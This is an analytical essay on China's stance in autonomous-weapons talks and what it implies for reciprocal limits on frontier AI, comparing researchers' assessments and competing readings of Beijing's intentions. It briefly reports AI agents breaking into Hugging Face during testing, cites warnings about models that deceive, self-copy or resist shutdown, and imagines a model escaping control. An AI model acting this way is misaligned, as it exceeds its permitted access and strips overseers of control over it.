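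China would give up almost nothing under its proposed ban on autonomous weapons, because the ban would probably not cover any weapon that an army would want. The law of war already forbids attacks that make no distinction between soldiers and civilians, and a commander would have little use for a machine that might attack his own troops and that nobody could switch off.

The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes researchers who interviewed members of China's delegation. The delegates didn't think China's definition was narrow, because they believed rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight at all, especially in the United States. That is a reason to ban weapons without oversight, but it doesn't explain why a weapon must also be indiscriminate and capable of learning before the ban applies.

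China's army has used a much wider definition. Kania cites its 2011 dictionary of military terms, which defines an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. The recallable drone fits that definition well.

### Votes and summits

Since 2023 the UN General Assembly has passed yearly non-binding resolutions on autonomous weapons, which go first to its disarmament committee, the First Committee. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) gives the committee's 2024 vote as 161 in favour, three against and 13 abstentions. In 2025 the committee voted 156 to five, and China was one of eight countries that abstained.

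According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), the 2025 text only called on CCW members to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". China prefers to work through the CCW, and a few weeks earlier it had told the same committee that it supported negotiating a binding instrument. But it wanted to wait until "the conditions are mature", meaning until states had agreed on what the weapons are and which of them the rules should cover. Its abstention suggests that this condition matters more to Beijing than its support for a binding instrument. The UN library's entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists China and Russia as additional sponsors, but this is probably a cataloguing error, since Russia had voted against the text in committee.

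In October 2026 the committee called for negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports 163 votes in favour. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China and eight other countries abstained. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French specialist, described China's position to the newspaper as a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

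China has also grown more distant from the summits on responsible military AI, which are held outside the UN. It endorsed the general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, as did the United States. It didn't endorse the more detailed blueprint from Seoul in September 2024, which included human control over nuclear weapons, though Xi agreed with Biden on a short version of that principle two months later. At the third summit, in Spain in early 2026, neither China nor the United States joined the declaration. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* attributes Washington's refusal to its fear that international rules would slow its technology and its unwillingness to write standards with China. If Beijing saw it the same way, it had little reason to accept limits that its main rival had just turned down.

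### The expert report and the review conference of 2026

The expert group finished three years of work on 4 September 2026 with a report that every member, including China, accepted. The group agreed on a working description of autonomous weapons, the need for control and human judgement, and measures to reduce risk and assign responsibility. It did not decide whether any of this should become law. Austria complained that a few unnamed delegations had brought last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed.

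The working description is wider than China's. Hours before the final session, the group's chair said for the record that the description depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its designers' purpose, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. He added that it covers a weapon if people specify only a class of targets and the machine decides which ones to attack. The recallable drone would fit if it chose among armoured vehicles, but might not if an officer had picked out a particular tank column in advance.

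Beijing can therefore accept a broader definition than its own, at least in a text that prohibits nothing. Türkiye's delegate said that the agreed elements created no new legal obligations and should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. Several other countries may well have accepted the report on the same understanding.

China's delegate spoke the following week at a meeting to prepare the CCW's five-yearly review conference. The United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is also automatically generated and has no official standing. In it, the delegate welcomes the report, supports the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and hopes for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next stage. The delegate doesn't mention a ban or a binding protocol. At the same session, Austria asked for a mandate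 to negotiate, and Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled on the first day, when Russia objected to the role of observers. It ended early on Saturday, 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and may recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

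*Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WFTV, describes the result as a softened agreement to continue talks. Activists it quotes blamed Russia and the United States. China got roughly what it had asked for in September and attracted little of the criticism.

### What the same approach would mean for frontier AI

If Beijing treated frontier AI as it has treated autonomous weapons, it would welcome talks about a limit and ask for agreement on definitions first. Agreeing on the definition of a term like superintelligence could take years.

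China would then probably propose a narrow definition that requires several conditions to be met at once. It might agree to prohibit a system only if it escapes human control, resists shutdown, improves itself and causes mass harm. A self-improving model that its developer could still switch off would be allowed, just as the drone with the button is. Under the scientists' red lines from the 2024 Beijing dialogue, by contrast, crossing any one line is enough. Anyone reading a future Chinese proposal should check whether a system must meet all the conditions or only one before considering how frightening they sound.

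The proposal would also restrict use but not development. Similar rules for AI would cover releasing a model or connecting it to important systems, but wouldn't limit training. China's domestic rules already exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. Restricting only use makes more sense for weapons than for AI, because a drone in storage doesn't kill anyone, while an AI system might do damage during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

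Beijing would want to negotiate through the UN or another body open to all countries. It has said so about AI in general, and it has taken this approach to autonomous weapons in Geneva. That process has been slow compared with frontier models, which change several times a year. In the ten years after China first proposed a protocol, the CCW produced an agreed list of elements and another two years of talks.

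Checks on compliance would be weak. The 2022 paper leaves enforcement to each country, and Mako finds that China reveals very little about how it reviews the legality of its new weapons. Under an equivalent agreement on frontier AI, each government would promise to supervise its own laboratories and report that they were complying. An American president would have trouble persuading Congress to agree to that, and a Chinese leader should be equally unwilling to accept it from Washington.

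### Where the comparison is weak

The Geneva record may exaggerate China's opposition to checks on AI in general, because autonomous weapons are unusually hard to verify. A few lines of software can determine whether a drone needs human approval to fire, and an army could change them the day after an inspection. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, where inspectors might at least count the chips. Military secrecy is also stronger than commercial secrecy. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download and test, which no army does with its targeting software. But these differences shrink when the armed forces use the same models or when a government decides that its laboratories are strategic assets.

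The two cases also differ in who bears the risk. An autonomous weapon mostly endangers the other side, so its owner gives up an advantage by accepting a ban. An AI system that escaped control could harm the country that built it as badly as any other. Kania points out that China's army has its own reasons to want control, because its command culture is highly centralised and it hesitates to give even human officers much autonomy. Two of the five features also describe a danger to the owner, namely that nobody can stop the weapon and that it learns beyond what people expect.

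Seen this way, China's list is more encouraging, because it shows that Beijing will consider a legal ban on machines their owners can't control. That loss of control is close to what people who worry about frontier AI want to prevent. But a ban on using such a machine comes late if, as Xue Lan warned in Hong Kong, developers may not know in advance when a model will cross a limit.

The other great powers have behaved much like China, and often worse. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel all opposed binding rules before the November conference, and that Washington wanted five years to draft voluntary guidelines. In 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one the year before, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military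 Use of AI*. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it, but China did not. Much of the pattern may therefore have little to do with China in particular, since strong military powers want to keep their options open.

Countries can also change their positions. France rejected negotiations in 2018, but by November 2026 it was one of at least 50 countries asking for a strict timetable to negotiate binding rules. China supported a protocol in 2016 but later supported one only when conditions are ripe.

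American and Russian opposition also meant that nobody ever tested China's offer. Beijing could propose a ban in 2018 and get credit for it, knowing that others would block it. Kania wondered whether the aim was to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose armed forces have to worry more about public opinion. She also noted that the Chinese military has tended to treat international law as something to use against an opponent. That explanation is plausible, but the offer could have been sincere even though China risked little by making it. Other countries could have found out by accepting it and starting to draft a ban.

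China has accepted much stricter terms outside the CCW. It belongs to the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and using chemical weapons and allows inspections of members' chemical plants. By then chemical weapons had limited military value, most major powers were joining, and countries that stayed out faced restrictions on buying certain chemicals. None of those conditions holds for autonomous weapons. A limit on frontier AI that met them would be a better test of Beijing's willingness to accept limits than any of its statements in Geneva.

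The next evidence will come from the expert group, which has until 2028 to recommend whether its instrument should be binding. China could support negotiating a binding protocol without waiting for conditions to mature. That would return it to the position it announced in April 2018. China would go further than it ever has if it extended its ban to development, or agreed that three of its five features are enough.

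## Assessments of whether China would accept reciprocal limits

China's record on autonomous weapons is one guide to how it might bargain over frontier AI. Researchers have also studied more directly whether China would accept reciprocal limits, by collecting statements from Chinese officials and scientists, tracing an idea through party documents, or working out what Beijing would gain or lose from a limit. None of them reports a Chinese official offering to hold back frontier models if others do the same, so they all have to infer China's answer from indirect evidence.

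### Collecting quotations

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compared public statements by prominent people in China and the United States. They first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (通用人工智能) and used the results to find more search terms, such as "existential risk" (生存风险). They prioritised officials and the academics who advise them, and Durgin translated statements that had no English version. For the United States, they looked for remarks by policymakers or testimony to government bodies. They sorted the quotations into Chinese, American and joint statements, and separated those about danger from those about international cooperation.

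They found that experts in both countries worry about general AI, systems that escape human control, and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself until it far surpasses people. The main difference was that Chinese texts also treat politically forbidden content as a safety problem.

The paper includes 12 Chinese quotations. Seven come from just two official texts, four from Xi's 2023 initiative and three from a TC260 standard. Only one of the seven, TC260's warning about models that deceive people or copy themselves, concerns an extreme danger. The other quotations about such dangers come from scientists. The agreement is therefore mostly between Chinese scientists and a mix of American politicians, executives and researchers.

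Wasil and Durgin also say they looked only for statements that acknowledge the risks. Such a search can show that a worry exists but not how common it is, and it would miss an official who thought the danger exaggerated. MIRI's list of promising signals has the same bias by design. None of the 12 quotations addresses what China would do if the United States restrained itself.

### Following an idea through the state

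Sheehan asks when a worry first appeared, who held it, and whether it later reached higher-ranking documents. His account starts with a 2021 paper in which Gao Wen and colleagues argued that general AI could improve itself repeatedly, and that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic." Five years later, Gao said in Hong Kong that development is paramount. He may not have changed his mind, because the paper's warning was about repeated self-improvement, and in Hong Kong he still made an exception for systems that rewrite their own goals.

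Sheehan thinks that when Chinese leaders called for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", as they had long done, the context usually pointed to national control over the technology. In 2024 he called binding agreements on frontier AI a "long shot", since the United States and China each have reason to suspect the other and to want to build the most powerful systems first. He saw more hope in narrow technical cooperation. During the Cold War the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing accidental nuclear detonations, because Americans were safer if Soviet weapons didn't go off by mistake. He added that nobody had yet invented an equivalent for AI.

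He also suggested that a state institution for frontier safety, or rules requiring developers to test for frontier risks, would show that concern was turning into policy. Neither had quite happened by late 2026, when China had an association of laboratories with an unclear mandate and was still preparing a mandatory standard for AI agents. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic but vital. The name suggests that the two countries would work on safety side by side, without a joint limit.

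Singer (2024) is more hopeful in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*. He cites a study guide on the July 2024 plenum, edited by Xi and three senior advisers, that ties AI safety to national security. This is good evidence because officials read such guides to learn what the leadership wants. But Singer also claims that the plenum saw a need for a new regulatory body, whereas the document asks for "oversight systems", which existing ministries could run.

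He thinks Britain and China could agree on emergency preparations, research into verification, and a framework under which developers would stop work on models that showed certain levels of risk. He chose these because they were unlikely to strengthen China's offensive abilities or expose anyone's secrets. Only the framework would involve a conditional halt, and he gives no evidence that Beijing wants one.

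### Working out the incentives

Chan asks why China would agree to a slowdown if it doesn't expect a crisis soon. American companies think AI may soon speed up its own development beyond human control. Chinese companies have less computing power and slower progress, so they believe this is far off, and he thinks Chinese policymakers agree. A slowdown would then require China to make sacrifices now to guard against a danger it doesn't expect soon.

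The argument is strong if Chan is right about what Beijing believes, but those beliefs may be changing. The same month, TC260 wrote that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development, and by December Xue Lan was saying that the process had begun.

According to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, says that Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior country. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century left officials wary of any deal that might slow the country's development or lock it into second place. Salib similarly thinks China will refuse permanent second place. If both are right, a freeze at today's level is the offer Beijing would like least, and an agreement becomes easier as China catches up.

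*Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a forum post, tests a treaty proposal by the campaign group ControlAI against China's domestic politics. It criticizes writers on treaties for treating countries as abstract pieces in a geopolitical game and overlooking their political structures. The criticism is useful because a Chinese leader who signed a cap would still need provinces and ministries to enforce it, and their AI adoption targets would give officials reasons to ignore violations.

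The most demanding proposal comes from MIRI's technical governance team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict both dangerous AI research and the scale of AI training, while still allowing people to use today's safe applications. No official Chinese text comes close to accepting such limits on China's own research and training.

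### Diplomatic talk while China catches up

The same evidence supports three different readings of Beijing's intentions. The most sceptical is that the warnings are diplomatic talk that requires little of Beijing while Chinese companies narrow the gap.

Chinese leaders have warned about AI for eight years without offering to hold back any frontier model. The 2025 action plan, which should have put their principles into practice, contains no red lines. In Geneva, China proposed banning a kind of autonomous weapon that hardly any army would want. Sounding responsible also benefits China, since it keeps the country involved in writing the rules and makes American refusals look selfish.

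Governments can use dialogue as leverage. American diplomats complain that China suspended climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. Sceptics can also point to company practice. A column in Jewish World Review reports that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results alongside any release over the past year.

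Qi Haotian, writing about military AI in the Tsinghua report by Xiao and colleagues, says neither country is "willing or likely to make concessions on its own initiative" over military advantage.

China's response to Amodei's essay in September 2026 is hard to explain if Beijing's warnings were meant to slow the Americans down. Amodei wanted American laboratories to go slower, so a cynical government could have praised him and kept building. Instead the foreign ministry and state media complained, though the essay's chip controls explain part of that reaction. A milder sceptical reading is still possible, in which leaders want to look responsible and would rather not discuss limits at all.

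Chinese commentators have the same suspicion about American companies. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) relays remarks that Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, made to the *Global Times*. He doubted that any company would really slow down, saying, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Each side can treat the other's conduct as proof, so the suspicion is hard to dispel by talking.

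### Real concern that could become a conditional commitment

Chinese leaders may also mean what they say, since the Communist Party has its own reasons to fear machines that nobody controls. Chan writes that Chinese officials warned this year that OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, could expose users' data. An American security company then used AI to develop an experimental tool that could rapidly compromise accounts on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion monthly users. State media widely covered the attack on Hugging Face.

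Researchers in both countries are also increasingly finding the same scientific evidence. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks produced results similar to Anthropic's. Officials in the two countries are therefore less likely to argue about whether the dangers exist.

A government that feared both uncontrolled AI and a stronger rival would behave roughly as Beijing does, refusing to slow down alone and continuing to build while it waits for an offer. China has taken a similar position on nuclear arms for decades, saying it will join reductions only after the United States and Russia cut their much larger arsenals. On this view, China has made no offer on frontier AI mainly because Washington hasn't made one either.

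Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, urged the US and Chinese governments to discuss steps to "moderate the speed" of AI development. It expected no treaty, but thought it would be more foolish not to try to find out whether China would accept reciprocal limits. Neither government's published account of the talks' results mentions such steps.

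The case that China would accept reciprocal limits is weakest where it infers a willingness to commit from concern about AI. A leader can fear a technology and still think the safest course is to have the best version of it. The nuclear precedent isn't entirely reassuring either, because China has never joined nuclear arms reductions, and setting a condition that others never meet has much the same effect as refusing. No serving Chinese leader has offered to limit frontier models if other countries do the same, though nothing has stopped them from doing so. Fu Ying came closest, after she had left office.

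### Limits on named dangers but not on progress

Some evidence fits a reading between these two, that China would accept bans on specific dangers but refuse any general cap. The rules China has accepted or proposed have usually targeted something specific, such as a machine that decides to launch nuclear weapons, a weapon nobody can switch off, or a chatbot that gives forbidden answers. Chinese officials and advisers object to proposals to slow AI in general. Gao's remarks in Hong Kong contain both parts of this position.

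A narrow ban would also avoid a conflict with the leadership's doctrine that "development is the greatest security," which is hard to reconcile with a cap on all large models. An AI agent breaking into a power grid, for example, would not count as development. Chan's list of shared fears includes several possible targets for such a ban, such as terrorists using AI to create viruses and autonomous systems hacking companies by accident.

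Lu Chuanying's essay in the Tsinghua report describes an American path that bets on ever more capable models and a Chinese path that spreads AI through the economy as general-purpose infrastructure. If China were pursuing only that path, a cap on the most capable models would hurt it less than the United States, and Beijing should find one easier to accept. But Lu also calls the pursuit of general AI a critical test of a state's ability to coordinate, and Chinese companies are working hard to match the best American models, so Beijing probably doesn't think it can do without frontier models.

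Danger is also hard to separate from progress. Recursive self-improvement is one of the named dangers, but using AI to build better AI is now a main source of progress. A rule that a person must approve each step would let most of this work continue, while a ban on AI doing AI research would amount to a slowdown. Chinese and American negotiators who agreed to prohibit "uncontrolled self-improvement" would still have to decide which of these they meant.

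### What Chinese sources ask for

Chinese officials have stated some of the conditions commonly attributed to China, and analysts have inferred others. The officials stated theirs as principles for governing AI in general, and none has presented them as conditions for accepting a limit on frontier models.

China's official position clearly includes a role for the UN. Xi's 2023 initiative included one, and Guo Jiakun repeated the position in September 2026. This need not rule out a bilateral start. In the Tsinghua report, Sun Chenghao denies that Chinese-American cooperation is meant to create a "G2" in which two powers decide for everyone, but he also writes that no effective framework can function without both of them. The two governments could agree first and then take the result to the UN, as he suggests for the nuclear understanding. The Trump administration's hostility to global regulation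 would be an obstacle at the UN stage.

China's official position also calls for equal treatment, in the form of an equal right to develop and use AI. Officials have not explained whether this means the same rule for everyone or the same chance to reach the frontier. An immediate worldwide freeze would apply the same rule to everyone but deny countries that are behind the chance to catch up. Zhao and Salib think that chance matters more to Beijing than a uniform rule, and they are probably right, given how often Chinese officials complain about being held back.

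Chinese officials constantly demand relief from chip controls, and TC260 lists such controls among the risks of AI. But officials have not offered restraint in return for chips, so the idea that China would accept such a trade is an inference. Washington doesn't seem keen on a trade either. A proposal to exchange chips for safety commitments failed in 2024, and in November 2026 Bessent said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

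Official texts describe respect for sovereignty as each country's right to govern AI according to its "national conditions". Analysts infer that China would resist foreign inspectors, which is consistent with its position in Geneva. Another concern is commercial, as some people in China suspect that requests to share safety data are a ruse to obtain technical secrets. Verification that revealed only how much computing power a data centre had used would be easier for China to accept than inspectors reading a company's code.

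Evidence of danger has the least official backing of the five conditions. Gong Ke said in Hong Kong that the pace of AI should depend on evidence, and CAICT ranked loss of control low because it seemed unlikely soon. Both are influential, but neither binds the state. Unlike the other four conditions, this one could be met by events without any negotiation.

### Chinese objections to the nuclear comparison

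Americans who think a deal is possible often cite the Cold War. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that Washington and Moscow worked together to prevent accidental escalation, restrain the spread of nuclear weapons, and limit chemical and biological arms. But *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the American think tank CFR, argues that nuclear negotiations achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened both governments. Chinese leaders have no similar experience, and CFR expects them to treat any limit on AI capabilities as arms control, which they distrust.

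CFR overstates how sheltered China was. In October 1969, Chinese leaders left Beijing because they feared a nuclear attack after border fighting with the Soviet Union. But the scare did not lead to an arms treaty, so CFR's larger point may stand.

Some Chinese scholars reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Crossing the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), attribute the comparison to two errors. Su and Jia teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and do not speak for the government.

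They call one the disruptive-technology error, which is to assume that nuclear technology and AI are similar because each stood out from other inventions of its time. They think AI resembles solar power more, because it has grown through open research and becomes valuable by spreading, while nuclear technology came from secret laboratories and has a few well-defined uses. The risks differ as well. A nuclear regulator knows what the danger is but may not know where it is. With AI, regulators and developers share a "common ignorance" (共同无知) of what the danger will be, so rival powers have no agreed line to defend.

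The other is the Cold War error. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little and led opposing blocs, whereas China and the United States depend on each other economically and many other countries matter. Nuclear controls could concentrate on scarce materials and large facilities, while AI depends on algorithms and data that spread easily. Su and Jia add that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is known for restricting latecomers. If governments expect an equivalent for AI, they may race to get ahead before the rules arrive. Announcing a cap several years in advance could therefore encourage such a race.

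Su and Jia's case is stronger against non-proliferation, which tries to keep a technology from spreading, than against a limit between the two leading countries. Training the largest models still takes huge numbers of scarce chips in data centres that satellites can see, and in that respect it looks more like enriching uranium than installing solar panels. Su and Jia themselves want regulators to focus on the components through which AI spreads instead of its final uses, and chips are the most obvious of these.

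Their "common ignorance" is also an argument for acting early, because governments that wait for agreed evidence of a danger nobody can foresee may wait too long. Su and Jia noted in 2025 that AI had not yet had its great crisis. The Hugging Face attack a year later was a warning, though far smaller than the Cuban missile crisis.

### Eight statements and the five tests

The five tests for a statement are how authoritative it is, how specific it is, whether the speaker gives anything up by making it, which audience it addresses and whether it depends on what others do. The column on what the speaker gives up involves the most judgement.

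| Statement | Authority | Specific? | Cost to China | Audience | Depends on others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to ban use of some autonomous weapons, April 2018 | Official delegation | Yes, but very narrow | Almost none | Foreign | Yes, as a treaty |
| Rules on generative AI, August 2023 | Binding | Yes, with pass marks from 2024 | Real, for companies | Domestic | No |
| Scientists' Beijing red lines, March 2024 | None | Yes, but without test scores | Potentially large | Both | Partly, through market access |
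| Lima understanding on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Highest | Yes, one act | Very little | Both | Mutual |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Conference text that China sent to the UN | Partly, with no threshold | None | Mostly foreign | No |
| Xi on loss of control, July 2026 | Highest | No | None | Both | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Non-binding guidance | On dangers, but not on when to stop | Little until it becomes a rule | Mostly domestic | No |
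| Guo on the slowdown, September 2026 | Spokesperson | No | None | Mostly foreign | No |

No statement meets every criterion. The rules that cost Chinese companies money apply regardless of what other countries do, and the official commitments that involve other countries require China to give up almost nothing. Only the scientists' red lines are specific, potentially burdensome and partly reciprocal, but they have no official authority. If a minister proposed similar red lines and specified a test and a failing score, that would be stronger evidence than anything else in the table.

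### Where the readings predict different things

Most of Beijing's statements fit all three readings, so more speeches about human control won't help to choose between them. Some events would.

| Event | If the warnings are diplomatic talk | If the concern could become a commitment | If China accepts only limits on named dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington offers a mutual, verified cap and relaxes chip controls | Beijing asks for definitions and a long UN process | Beijing negotiates the level and the checks | Beijing declines and proposes banned behaviours |
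| Testers from both countries compare methods | They exchange documents | They agree on scores that stop training | They agree on failing scores for hacking, weapons or escape |
| A Chinese model escapes and does serious damage | Officials restrict the news | Beijing halts similar training and seeks a mutual halt | Beijing bans the behaviour and training continues |
| China takes the lead in AI | Warnings fade | Warnings continue, and offers may follow | Little changes |

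Some evidence already bears on the last row. According to Sputnik, Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index* puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Chinese leaders' warnings grew stronger as the gap narrowed, which counts against the idea that the warnings were only a way to buy time. This is not strong evidence, because China has not overtaken the United States and warnings are easy to issue.

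An offer from China would also be harder to interpret once it was ahead, because a freeze would then protect its lead. Proposing a freeze from second place means giving something up, so a Chinese offer to freeze frontier training would be most convincing now, when Zhao and Salib think it least likely.

The incident channel provides an easier test. If Beijing used it to report a failure of a Chinese model that Washington didn't already know about, it would be accepting embarrassment for the sake of safety. That would be hard to explain as mere talk, but it would fit either of the other readings. Someone would have to propose a general cap to distinguish between those two.
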